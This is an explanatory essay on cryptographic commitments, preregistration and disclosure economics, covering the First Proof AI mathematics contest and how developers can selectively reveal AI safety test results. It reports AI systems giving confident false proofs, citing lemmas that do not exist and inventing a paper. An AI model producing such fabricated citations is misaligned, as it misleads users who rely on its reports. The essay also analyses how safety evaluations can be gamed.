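In *First Proof*, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) had an easier task, because they could reveal everything at once without harming anyone. They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve research questions without an expert's help. A system may look up the answer to a published question, so they took ten questions from their own unfinished papers. They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had not published the solutions. On 5 February they released the questions with encrypted answers and announced that they would reveal the answers on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions with any system, and there was no formal grading scheme.

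The organisers committed to their answers by publishing them encrypted and keeping back the key. Entrants could see that a fixed text existed and knew when they would be able to read it. Afterwards, Abouzaid and colleagues stated that the released solutions were identical to those they had encrypted on 5 February, which anyone with the encrypted files and the key could check.

Encryption is not always binding, however. With a one-time pad, the sender encrypts a message by adding a random key of the same length, and can later compute a false key that decrypts the same ciphertext to any other message of that length. With ordinary file encryption, it would be very hard to find a second key that produced ten coherent proofs, so the doubt is slight in this case. Publishing a hash of the answers would have removed it with almost no effort.

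Traces of the sealed answers existed elsewhere. Martin Hairer, one of the organisers, had once posted a short sketch of the proof for question 1 on his website. ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. The organisers had also tried their questions on commercial systems over several weeks before the contest. They switched off the setting that allows training on users' data, but by their account Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI kept them for thirty.

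### What the AI systems solved

On 4 and 5 February the organisers gave the final questions to Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used one version of the prompt that allowed web searches and another that prohibited them. The systems produced confident proofs for every question, but only those for 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

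Neither success was entirely original. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that the question's author had helped to publish in 2024. On question 10, the AI solution was faster than the organisers' own, but its main idea came from an older paper that it did not cite. Among the failures, the systems gave a trivial answer to question 3 that the question had ruled out, and ChatGPT responded to question 6 that it could not find an answer. On question 5, some runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and one made up an entire paper.

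OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model was still in training during the contest. It solved questions 9 and 10 first, then question 6, and question 4 two days after that. OpenAI posted all ten attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of Saturday 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of them had a high chance of being correct, and mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one. By 20 February, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI had given up its proof for question 2 but still stood by its proofs for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

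Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later also counted five apparently correct proofs from OpenAI. It counted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia system, though experts disagreed about one of those. Together, the two companies had solved up to eight questions at least in part. People relying on public models had solved a total of three, including the two from the organisers' own tests.

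### When the entrants had their proofs

The encrypted answers recorded what the organisers knew on 5 February, but not what the entrants knew. Scientific American reported that the answers were released early on Saturday 14 February, the same day OpenAI posted its proofs. When two texts appear so close together, an outsider may want proof that neither drew on the other. A hash of OpenAI's proofs, posted on 12 February, would have supplied it without revealing the solutions to other entrants. It is unclear whether any entrant published a hash, and OpenAI mentions none in its account of 20 February. OpenAI's mistake on question 2 is some evidence that it worked independently, since it would be unlikely to have got that question wrong if it had copied the official answers.

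Other entrants dated their work by publishing it openly. Althofer and Wolz (2026), in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition*, posted dated notes from 10 February and found most of their answers less than satisfying. *Lean 4 Formal Verification of 8/10 #1stProof Problems* (2026) appeared on a public archive on 13 February with a claim that eight solutions had been verified by computer. That claim is hard to reconcile with the later count of three for all public efforts. A computer can check a proof of the formal version of a question, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal version matches the original.

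A similar contest in July built hashes into its rules. Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project on formulas for mathematical constants, encrypted its own proofs and asked entrants not to post full solutions before 1 August. A table on its website listed each submission's SHA-256 hash, the entrant's name and the time to the second. The table shows one entry that arrived almost three minutes after the 23:59 deadline and an entrant who sent the same two files twice. It also shows 26 submissions from one entrant, who could otherwise have presented the best of them as the only attempt.

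### How long it took to judge the proofs

Once the organisers released the key, anyone could check the timing in minutes, but judging the AI proofs took weeks of experts' time. The organiser Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that the first round had taught the team how hard it was to check the results. According to the magazine, the AI proofs sometimes contained a serious error in a long, dull calculation, where readers could easily miss it. Abouzaid knew that one AI proof for his own question, number 8, must have a gap because it never dealt with an obvious difficulty, but he still had to read it carefully to find the false step.

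It was also unclear how much of the work the AI systems had done themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had suggested retrying promising strategies, had asked for fuller explanations after hearing from experts, and for some questions had picked the best of several attempts. Google said its method involved no human intervention, but outsiders could not check that. Hashes of the finished proofs would not have helped, because a proof looks the same whether or not a person helped the model produce it.

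The organisers ran the tests themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the autonomy of the systems in the first round as "not verified" and says correctness was judged by informal consensus. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on computers they had rented, with a 24-hour limit and no human help after the start, and kept complete logs. About thirty expert referees then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees read each solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

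The referees worked in person over two days, and grading took five days in total. They noticed that the AI solutions tended to be very careful in routine steps but rushed in the hardest ones. Some referees had to ask the editors to clarify the boundaries between grades. This difficulty would matter much more if an expert's verdict decided whether somebody lost a deposit.

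## What stops a party from revealing only the results that suit it?

A person with no foresight can produce a perfect record of ten sealed predictions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The forecaster commits to each set with its own nonce and publishes the 1,024 strings under different names. When the answers come in, the forecaster opens the commitment to the one correct set. The string matches and the date is genuine. Nobody can tell that the other 1,023 strings came from the same person, or even that they concern the same questions.

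A party could use a Merkle tree to hide all 1,024 sets behind a single root. But opening one leaf would require revealing ten further hashes, from which an alert reader would infer that the tree had room for 1,024 predictions.

In January 2011, Quirinus_Quirrell posted the hash of a prediction on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *A Sealed Prediction*, and promised to write about the prediction later. Nearly eight years later, Quirrell had still not revealed it in the thread. One commenter, who had seen many hashed predictions but never a revealed one, wrote that a success would now be about as impressive as a lottery win, given "the number of losing lottery tickets lying about".

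The trick also works with real tests. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a new training method makes AI systems safer, but the method has no effect. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The evaluator commits to a separate report on each run and opens only one that shows an improvement, and every figure in that report is true.

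The developer with the sealed March report wants a low score instead. If each run of its system has a 70% chance of reaching the danger level of ten successes, the developer still has an 83% chance of getting at least one reassuring report from five runs.

Readers who know the number of runs can set a stricter standard of evidence. With 20 runs, they could require a result that chance produces only once in 400 runs, which brings the risk of a false finding across all 20 back to just under 5%. Readers therefore need the number of runs as much as the result, but an opened commitment doesn't disclose it.

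One remedy is to require that every commitment be opened. In *Sealed Predictions*, George describes a web service that automatically opens each sealed claim on a fixed date. Each claim has a public premise, and users cannot delete their claims. If a forecaster tried the 1,024-string trick, the service would publish the 1,023 wrong answers too, even if they were submitted under different names. But George holds the keys and could read any claim early. Automatic opening also suits a football prediction better than a report on working attacks, because the software makers may need more time than the fixed date allows.

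### Reading silence as bad news

The audience can also put pressure on a silent claimant without cryptography, by assuming the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

Suppose a test gives each AI system a safety score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot forge a score. The audience rates a published system at its score and a silent developer's system at the average score of all silent developers. If only developers above 80 published, the silent ones would average 40, so every silent developer above 40 would gain by publishing. Once they did, the silent average would fall to 20, everyone above 20 would publish,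 and the average would fall to 10. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until even a developer with a score of 3 publishes to avoid being mistaken for one with 0.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves that the process cannot stop partway. If the audience rates silence at some score *S* above 0, every developer above *S* publishes. The silent developers then all have scores of *S* or less, so their average is below *S* and the audience's rating is too high. This is true for any *S* above 0, so the only accurate rating for silence is 0.

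The argument needs the audience to know that every developer has a score, and to draw the right inference from silence, which experimenters have tested in the laboratory. It also needs publication to cost nothing. Let publishing cost the developer the equivalent of *c* points, because it has to pay for checking or because rivals learn something useful. The developer at the threshold *T* gets *T* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets the average of everyone below it, which is *T*/2. It is indifferent when

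*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

If publishing does a developer as much harm as losing 10 points, developers keep every score below 20 hidden, and at 50 points nobody publishes. A commitment with a later opening helps because the harm often shrinks with time. A developer that would rationally have stayed silent in March may be willing to publish once the software makers have fixed the flaws.

### When the audience does not know whether evidence exists

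A more basic difficulty is that a silent developer may have no results to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its earnings. In his model, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

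The same model applies to the safety scores. Let *e* be the probability that a developer has a score. The audience expects 50 from a developer that has never run the test. Developers with scores above some threshold *T* publish, and those below it stay silent. The silent group then has two parts:

- developers without a score, who have weight 1 − *e* and an average of 50
- developers hiding a score below *T*, who have weight *e* × *T*/100 and an average of *T*/2

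A developer whose score is exactly *T* must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so *T* has to equal the average of the silent group:

*T* = [50(1 − *e*) + *e* × (*T*/100) × (*T*/2)] / [(1 − *e*) + *e* × *T*/100].

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

*eT*²/200 + (1 − *e*)*T* − 50(1 − *e*) = 0.

Its positive solution has a simple form. With *s* = √(1 − *e*),

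*T* = 100 × *s* / (1 + *s*).

If *e* = 0.5, then *s* is about 0.71 and *T* is about 41. If *e* = 0.9, *s* is about 0.32 and *T* is about 24. In this example *s* is also the probability that a developer is silent, and 1 − *s* is the share of silent developers who are hiding something.

| Probability that a score exists | Developers hide scores below | Share of developers who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a score |
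|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

When *e* = 0.5, the audience values silent developers' systems at 41, which is correct on average. But it gives the same 41 to a developer that is hiding a score of 5 and to one that never ran the test and deserves 50. Concealment by others therefore lowers the honest untested developer's rating by 9 points.

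The threshold for disclosure also falls slowly as the audience becomes more certain that a score exists. Even when the audience is 99% sure, a developer with a score of 8 does better to keep quiet. Smith shows that if results follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure does not depend on their average or spread. Frequent publication is therefore not a sign of quality, since a developer known for safe systems is no more likely to publish than any other.

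Smith suggests that Dye's model fits drug development well, because outsiders don't know when trial results arrive. AI testing is similar, since rerunning a test with a new prompt may take an afternoon and the company doesn't have to tell outsiders about it.

### Committing before the result

A commitment can remove the doubt that Dye's model depends on. If the audience knows that a developer has a result, *e* is 1 for that developer and unravelling applies again, so the audience treats a refusal to open the commitment as bad news.

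Reading an unopened commitment as a failure prevents selective disclosure only if the developer has to commit before it knows the result. If it can see the score first, it can respond to a bad one by publishing no commitment at all, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that never ran the test.

The developer therefore has to announce the test before it knows the result. Scientists call this preregistration. In February, the developer registers that it will run the 100 tasks once in March, that ten successes count as dangerous, and that it will open the report by 30 September. In March it commits to the report. If the report is still unopened in October, the audience knows that a result should exist and can draw its own conclusion. A crash or a lost nonce could also explain the missed deadline, so the developer should register what it will publish in those cases too.

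The announcement has to be readable. If the developer published only a hash of its plan, the audience would not know to expect a result on this test, and the developer could withhold both the plan and the score. The developer can still keep the tasks secret by putting only their hash in the public plan.

A plan with gaps leaves room for choosing later. The developer has to fix at least:

- the version of the system, and the prompts and tools it will get
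- the tasks, or a hash of them
- the rules for scoring
- the pass mark
- the number of runs, and when it may stop or repeat one
- the date for opening the report

Scoring involves a choice when an AI system refuses a task or gives an unreadable answer, because the developer could drop the task, repeat it or count it as a failure. If the system refuses 30 of the 100 tasks, counting the refusals as failures might give four successes, while repeating each refused task until the system tries it might give twelve. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that requires researchers to make this choice beforehand.

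The same template requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many versions of the prompt they tried. Readers need to know if someone tried fifteen prompts before settling on one, even though that person may have done nothing wrong. Pilot runs are also the easiest way around preregistration. A developer can run the whole test in private, see a good score, register the test the next day and run it again, because the audience has to rely on the developer's own account of its pilot runs.

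A researcher can rule out private trial runs by registering a test of something that does not exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing language models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the criteria for which future models would count. They then tested the six eligible models that four companies released afterwards, whose results nobody on the team could have known in March.

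A developer testing its own system cannot use this method directly, because it has the system long before anyone else does. An outside evaluator could get a similar effect by choosing the tasks after the developer registers. The developer could still practice on similar tasks, but it could not wait to see whether it passed this test before deciding to register.

### Preregistration of AI tests so far

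Few AI evaluations make their criteria easy to check. The creator of PRML, a registration tool, wrote in a Manifund funding request that Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. He read all 29 of its published case studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that a reader could work out the rule for passing in three of them, and that only one stated a numerical threshold. He was seeking money to fix this problem, but he published his notes on each document, so others can check his count.

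PRML uses a hash to commit the user to a test plan. Before a test, the user fills in nine fields, including the threshold, the measure, the dataset and the random seed. The tool then hashes the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. PRML's author claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first". The tool does not yet have a standard way to tie the registered plan to evidence from the run that followed, so a developer could register one plan, run the test ten times and report only the run it liked. One assurance firm told the author that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may be enough for a client who trusts the firm, but a regulator or member of the public who has never seen the plan cannot check that the criteria were fixed first.

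The Manifund page also cites a survey of 635 AI benchmarks, from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), in which the preregistration field was filled in for 0.0% of them. That figure probably overstates the neglect, because the survey drew its records from published documents and left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, so some plans may exist elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* also reports that for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark examined, only one party had reported a result. Outsiders therefore seldom have a second score that might expose a flattering choice of runs.

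*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) used strict registration. Before collecting each set of data, the researchers hashed a file of thresholds, evaluation sets and ready-written conclusions. Each possible outcome had its own prepared wording, so a failure could not be written up as a qualified success. All three first-stage tests failed, and the paper reports all three. The hash by itself is weak protection because it was made with MD5, an old hash function with the same weakness as SHA-1. The three published failures are better evidence that the researchers kept to the plan.

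Software can enforce part of the plan. The experiment program in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) will not start unless the protocol matches the version already on file, byte for byte. One of the fifteen planned runs kept failing for technical reasons. Before its fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, and they recorded it that way when it failed. The software check works well for researchers who want to keep to their own rules, but a dishonest team could copy the program, remove the check and run the tests on another computer.

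A reliably dated plan doesn't prevent anyone from looking at results early either. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers deposited their protocol with an outside archive and planned to keep the results closed until all sixty training runs had finished. Their software instead evaluated each run as it ended, so people had seen outcomes before they corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 and reached their verdict. The researchers disclosed this and reported that they made no change to the scientific protocol in response to the results. Without their disclosure, a reader with the archived plan would have had no reason to suspect that anyone had seen results early.

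### Can the audience gain by promising a response?

An audience such as a regulator might try to draw out bad results by announcing its response in advance, for example by promising to treat an admitted failure more leniently than silence. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove in *Evidence Games* that in a large class of cases, the audience gains nothing from such promises compared with waiting to see what the claimant publishes and then judging it.

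Their main example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays every silent professor the average for the group:

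(50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50.

The dean could instead announce a pay scale beforehand, hoping to separate the professors with bad evidence from those with none. A professor will show a rejection letter only if doing so pays at least as much as silence. But professors with rejection letters are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move at least one group's salary further from its true value. The dean does best by paying 90 for good evidence and 50 otherwise, as before.

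A variation in the same paper is closer to revealing only some test runs. Some professors have one acceptance and one rejection and are worth 42. They show the acceptance and hide the rejection, so the dean cannot tell them from professors who have only good news and are worth 102. The dean pays both groups 90, their average value, and again cannot do better by announcing a pay scale.

Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to silence. If the best policy is to respond to silence as a rational observer would, a court loses accuracy by promising not to hold silence against a defendant. The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should not promise to ignore a developer's failure to open a commitment. The model leaves out other reasons for the right to silence, such as protecting people from coercion. Holding silence against people also means that the innocent professor who stays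 silent gets 50 instead of 60.

The theorem depends on the claimant always wanting the highest possible rating. Hart and colleagues give a case where the claimant does not. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without a promise, they stay silent and everyone gets 45. But the dean could promise 35 for bad evidence and 65 for silence. Both salaries are 15 away from what a professor with bad evidence wants, so that professor is willing to show the evidence. The dean then misses each professor's worth by 5 instead of 15. The promise has to be binding, because once the dean can tell who has bad evidence, the dean would rather pay 30 and 60. A developer could be in a similar position if it would be liable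 for customers who trusted its system too much.

The theorem also takes the evidence as given, but a developer decides which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) models a sender who starts out knowing nothing, privately chooses the tests, and then chooses which results to show. This sender can break its promises at both stages. Hart and colleagues' result is therefore not an argument against compulsory preregistration, which changes what evidence exists and what the audience knows about it.

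Promises about payment can have effects that promises about interpretation do not. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies players who commit to paying each other, or to destroying their own money, without committing to what they will disclose. If the number of actions is finite and the audience commits first, an efficient outcome is always possible. There is no such guarantee when the claimant commits first or both commit together. But letting the audience commit first can also support outcomes that leave the players badly off.

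### When disclosure helps a rival

A party's silence is harder to interpret when disclosing good results could also harm it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the future earnings of the company that holds it. For example, a developer might have found a cheap training method that makes its system both safer and more capable. Publishing the test results would reassure customers but also show competitors that the method works.

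As Smith explains, rivals' effect on a company's willingness to publish depends on what its results mean for them. If the company's success discourages rivals because they cannot copy it, both customers and rivals give the company a reason to publish. If its success shows that the whole market is promising, publication invites competition. In some models of the second case, the company publishes only moderate results. It hides bad results from investors and excellent ones from rivals, so an audience that treats every silence as bad news will sometimes mistake excellent results for bad ones.

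Being able to prove its results can harm a party. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a claimant that would rather keep the audience uninformed, because a fully informed audience would take all the gains from their dealings. The claimant can do as well by choosing what to disclose after learning the facts as by committing to a disclosure policy in advance. In some equilibria, though, it does worse than if it could prove nothing, because the audience would have no reason to hold silence against a claimant that had no way to prove its results.

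### Conditional disclosure

Sometimes a party would disclose its information if it could control what the other side did next. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates this with two countries disputing a territory. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

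In an illustrative example, the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.2 if weak, and Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 1 does best on average by offering a share of 0.1, which only a weak opponent would accept. A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it fights. If it admitted inspectors, Country 1 would raise the offer to 0.5 but would then attack the weak point. If that attack took 0.2 from Country 2, disclosure would leave it with 0.3. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight a war that both would have avoided with better information.

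Now suppose Country 2 can admit the inspectors on condition that Country 1 has already bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.6 and to leave the weak point alone. A strong Country 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and Country 1 keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it could expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, generalize the idea. Each party submits a device that sets out when to disclose and how to act afterwards. The devices disclose to parties whose own devices match the agreed plan, and any other party is told nothing and punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, in which each party, given what it knows, expects to do at least as well as it would under the harshest punishment the others could impose.

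Conditions of this kind can leave each side waiting for the other to disclose first. Devices that recognize exact copies of themselves avoid this problem but reject a willing partner whose code differs. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead propose a program that simulates the other party's program to see whether it would cooperate. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without completing the check, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this, but its gain is at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by ((1 − ε)^−2 − 1), or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

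Each party also has to verify that the program it has read is the one that will act, and reading the program may expose the secret it protects. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed computer that deletes its contents if a copy tries to take forbidden information out. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for their scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitments may not work together.

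A simpler solution works if the claimant can reveal the reassuring fact without revealing the dangerous one. If inspectors could measure the army without finding the weak point, a strong country would admit them unconditionally. Others would then infer that any country refusing inspection was weak, which is the usual unravelling argument. Similarly, a developer can commit to its results in a Merkle tree, then open the score and keep the attacks sealed.

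Two laboratories might agree to exchange test reports whose facts cannot be separated. Even if both commit to their reports beforehand, the laboratory that opens first reveals its whole report, and the other can then refuse to open. They could give both reports to a neutral holder who releases them together, or each could deposit money that it loses if it refuses.

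## How does a deposit make a party reveal what it committed to?

If the forecaster with 1,024 sealed predictions had to deposit $100 with each one, leaving 1,023 of them sealed would forfeit $102,300. The trick would still be profitable if a perfect record were worth more than that. The most complete theory of how large a deposit must be to make someone open a commitment comes from auctions, where a seller can commit to fake bids and open only the ones that help.

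### Forfeiture without a judge

Anyone can see whether a commitment is still closed after its deadline, so a computer program can collect the fine. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin*, used the digital currency Bitcoin for this purpose, because its transactions can carry conditions as well as money. Ma, Qi and Lv (2021), in *Three-Party Integer Comparison and Applications*, describe a scheme of this kind that needs three transactions:

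1. Commit. The claimant publishes a hash commitment in a transaction that also locks up the deposit.
2. Open. Before the deadline, the claimant opens the commitment in a second transaction, which returns the deposit.
3. Fuse. At the start, the claimant also signs a transaction that pays the deposit to the recipient, and hands it over. If the claimant misses the deadline, the recipient publishes this transaction and collects the money.

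The claimant signs the penalty in advance, so the recipient can collect it without a court or the claimant's further cooperation. The network checks only the hash and the time. The parties have to choose the size of the deposit themselves.

### Cheating that nobody can see

In a second-price auction, buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Buyers can safely bid what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. However, the seller can invent a second-highest bid. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) describe a buyer who bids $100, wins, and has to pay $99, with no way to find out whether a rival really bid $99. They also quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

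Akbarpour and Li call a seller's deviation from the auction rules safe if everything each buyer sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the seller can't gain from any safe deviation. An evaluator that runs a test five times and opens one report makes a safe deviation, because its audience sees what it would have seen after a single run.

Their main result is a trilemma. Sellers would like an auction to take a single round of sealed bids, to give buyers no reason to bid anything but their true value, and to be credible. Among auctions that earn the seller as much as possible and charge only the winner, none has all three properties:

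| Auction | One round | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price (the winner pays its own bid) | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending (the price rises until one buyer is left) | no | yes | yes |

In a first-price auction, the seller has nothing to misreport because winners know their own bids. An ascending auction is credible because fake bids are risky. A seller who uses them to push the price above the reserve, the lowest price it will accept, may drive away the only real buyer.

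Akbarpour and Li assume that buyers know everything about the seller except whether it is cheating. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller privately knows its cost, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, although an ascending auction can still work.

### The Deferred Revelation Auction

Ferreira and Weinberg avoid the trilemma by adding commitments and fines. In their Deferred Revelation Auction, each buyer first commits to a bid, and the seller forwards every commitment to all the buyers. The buyers then open their commitments, and the seller forwards the openings. If the buyers' values come from the same distribution, the highest opened bid wins, provided it exceeds the reserve, and the winner pays the reserve or the next opened bid, whichever is higher. Any buyer who commits but does not open their commitment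 pays a fine to the winner.

Commitments stop the seller from inventing a $99 bid after seeing one of $100. But the seller can still commit to several fake bids in advance, under invented names, and open whichever turns out to be useful. The auction can't wait until every bid is open, because a buyer may lose its connection or a saboteur may commit and disappear. Restarting would be worse, because the seller would already have seen some real bids. So the rules have to ignore unopened bids, which lets the seller abandon the fake bids it doesn't need.

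Ferreira and Weinberg illustrate this with one real buyer, who doesn't know that nobody else is bidding. The buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest seller with a reserve of 1 always sells at 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to open:

- If the buyer bid 2, the seller opens the fake bid. The real buyer wins the tie and pays 2.
- If the buyer bid 1, the seller leaves the fake bid closed and sells at 1.

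The dishonest seller earns 1.5 on average.

Now suppose the seller is fined 1 for hiding a bid. It still gets 2 from a buyer who bid 2. If the buyer bid 1, the seller can open the fake bid, which wins and leaves the item unsold, or hide it, collect 1 from the buyer and pay the fine of 1. Either way it earns nothing, so its average earnings fall to 1, the same as an honest seller's. With a smaller fine *f*, the average would be 1 + (1 − *f*)/2, so the seller would still earn more by cheating.

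The fine works only if the commitment is binding. A seller who could open the fake bid as either 1 or 2 would match the buyer's bid every time, earn 1.5 again and never owe the fine.

### How large the fine must be

If everyone knows that no buyer values the item above some maximum, a fine just above that maximum is enough, because no sale could cover it. Such a fine may be far larger than the item's usual price. Ferreira and Weinberg's main theorem requires only a fine equal to the monopoly reserve, however many buyers take part. The monopoly reserve is the price a seller would choose if it faced a single buyer.

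The theorem applies when buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate, meaning that a small price rise loses at least as large a share of the remaining buyers at a high price as at a low one. An exponential distribution with an average of 1 only just meets this condition, because the share stays constant. The probability that a buyer's value exceeds *x* is *e*^(−*x*), so a seller who asks for *x* earns *x* × *e*^(−*x*) on average. These earnings peak at about 0.37 when the price is 1, so the fine is also 1.

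A short calculation with one buyer shows why this is enough. Let *v* be the buyer's value and *B* > 1 the seller's highest fake bid.

- If *v* is above *B*, the buyer wins whatever the seller hides and pays at most *B*. These cases add at most *B* × *e*^(−*B*) to the seller's average revenue.
- If *v* is below *B*, the seller can make a sale only by hiding at least one fake bid. The buyer pays at most *v* and the seller loses at least 1, so the seller keeps at most *v* − 1.

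Summing *v* − 1 over all values above *B*, weighted by probability, also gives *B* × *e*^(−*B*). So in both cases the seller earns no more than if it received *v* − 1 from every buyer whose value is above 1. That would average 0.37, which is what an honest seller earns.

In this example, *v* − 1 is what economists call the buyer's virtual value. The general formula is *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*), where *F*(*v*) is the probability that the value is at most *v* and *f* here is the probability density. In any auction where buyers bid truthfully, the seller's average revenue equals the winner's average virtual value. If a sale required hiding a bid, the seller can keep at most *v* minus the monopoly reserve, and with a monotone hazard rate this amount never exceeds the virtual value.

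*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) uses the same exponential distribution to prove that a smaller fine is not enough in general. Suppose the fine is 0.9 and the seller commits to a fake bid of 1.1. Among buyers who value the item at 1 or more, about 90.5% value it above 1.1 and pay an extra 0.1. For the other 9.5%, the seller hides the fake bid and pays the fine. On average, the seller gains about 0.005 per buyer. With a fine of 1, it would lose about 0.005 per buyer.

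### When no fine is large enough

For some distributions of buyers' values, no fine is large enough to keep the seller honest. One example is the equal-revenue distribution, in which the probability that a buyer's value is at least *x* is 1/*x*, for every *x* from 1 upwards. Any price of at least 1 then earns 1 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. An honest seller who faces one such buyer therefore earns 1 on average.

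Suppose the fine is a million for each hidden bid. Ferreira and Weinberg's seller commits to ten fake bids, rising by factors of 100 from 10^8 to 10^26. If the buyer's bid is below all ten, the seller opens them all, makes no sale and owes no fine. Otherwise, the seller opens the fake bids that the buyer beat and hides the rest, and the buyer pays the highest opened fake bid.

The seller owes a fine only if the buyer's value reaches 10^8, which happens with probability 1/10^8. It can owe at most ten fines, or 10^7 in total, so fines cost it at most 0.1 on average. The buyer pays exactly 10^8 when its value lies between 10^8 and 10^10, which has probability 0.99/10^8, and this adds 0.99 to the average revenue. Each of the other nine fake bids adds at least as much. The seller therefore earns at least 9.9 − 0.1 = 9.8 on average, almost ten times what an honest seller gets.

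With *n* fake bids, the seller earns at least *n* − 2/*n*, so its profit has no limit. Raising the fine doesn't prevent this. If the fine were a thousand times larger, the seller would submit a thousand times as many fake bids and owe the fine a thousand times less often.

No real buyer values anything at 10^26, and if valuations have any fixed ceiling, the simple rule of setting the fine above it works again. The proof still shows that deposits are bad at deterring claimants who expect to fail almost every time but hope for an enormous gain when they succeed.

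Other distributions have tails between these extremes, such as one where the probability of a value of at least *x* is 1/*x*². Ferreira and Weinberg show that a large enough fine can limit the gain from cheating on these distributions to any share of revenue, however small, but the required fine grows with the number of buyers. For ten buyers and a limit of about 1%, their formula gives a fine of 160,000 times the monopoly reserve.

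Essaidi and colleagues, whose work Ganesh and Zhang extend, found a cheaper solution for difficult distributions. Buyers commit to their bids, and the price then rises in large steps, such as doublings. The deposit starts at the monopoly reserve, and buyers must add to it to stay in. If all the remaining buyers leave at the same step, they open their bids to settle who won. The seller therefore loses more by abandoning a fake bid the longer it waits, which makes the auction credible for every distribution. A claimant could similarly add to its deposit each time it asks for more time before opening.

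### Private messages and public ledgers

The 160,000-fold fine is so large partly because Ferreira and Weinberg let the seller talk to each buyer separately. The seller can persuade most buyers to open their commitments before the last buyer has seen any commitments, and then invent a fake bid based on what it has learned.

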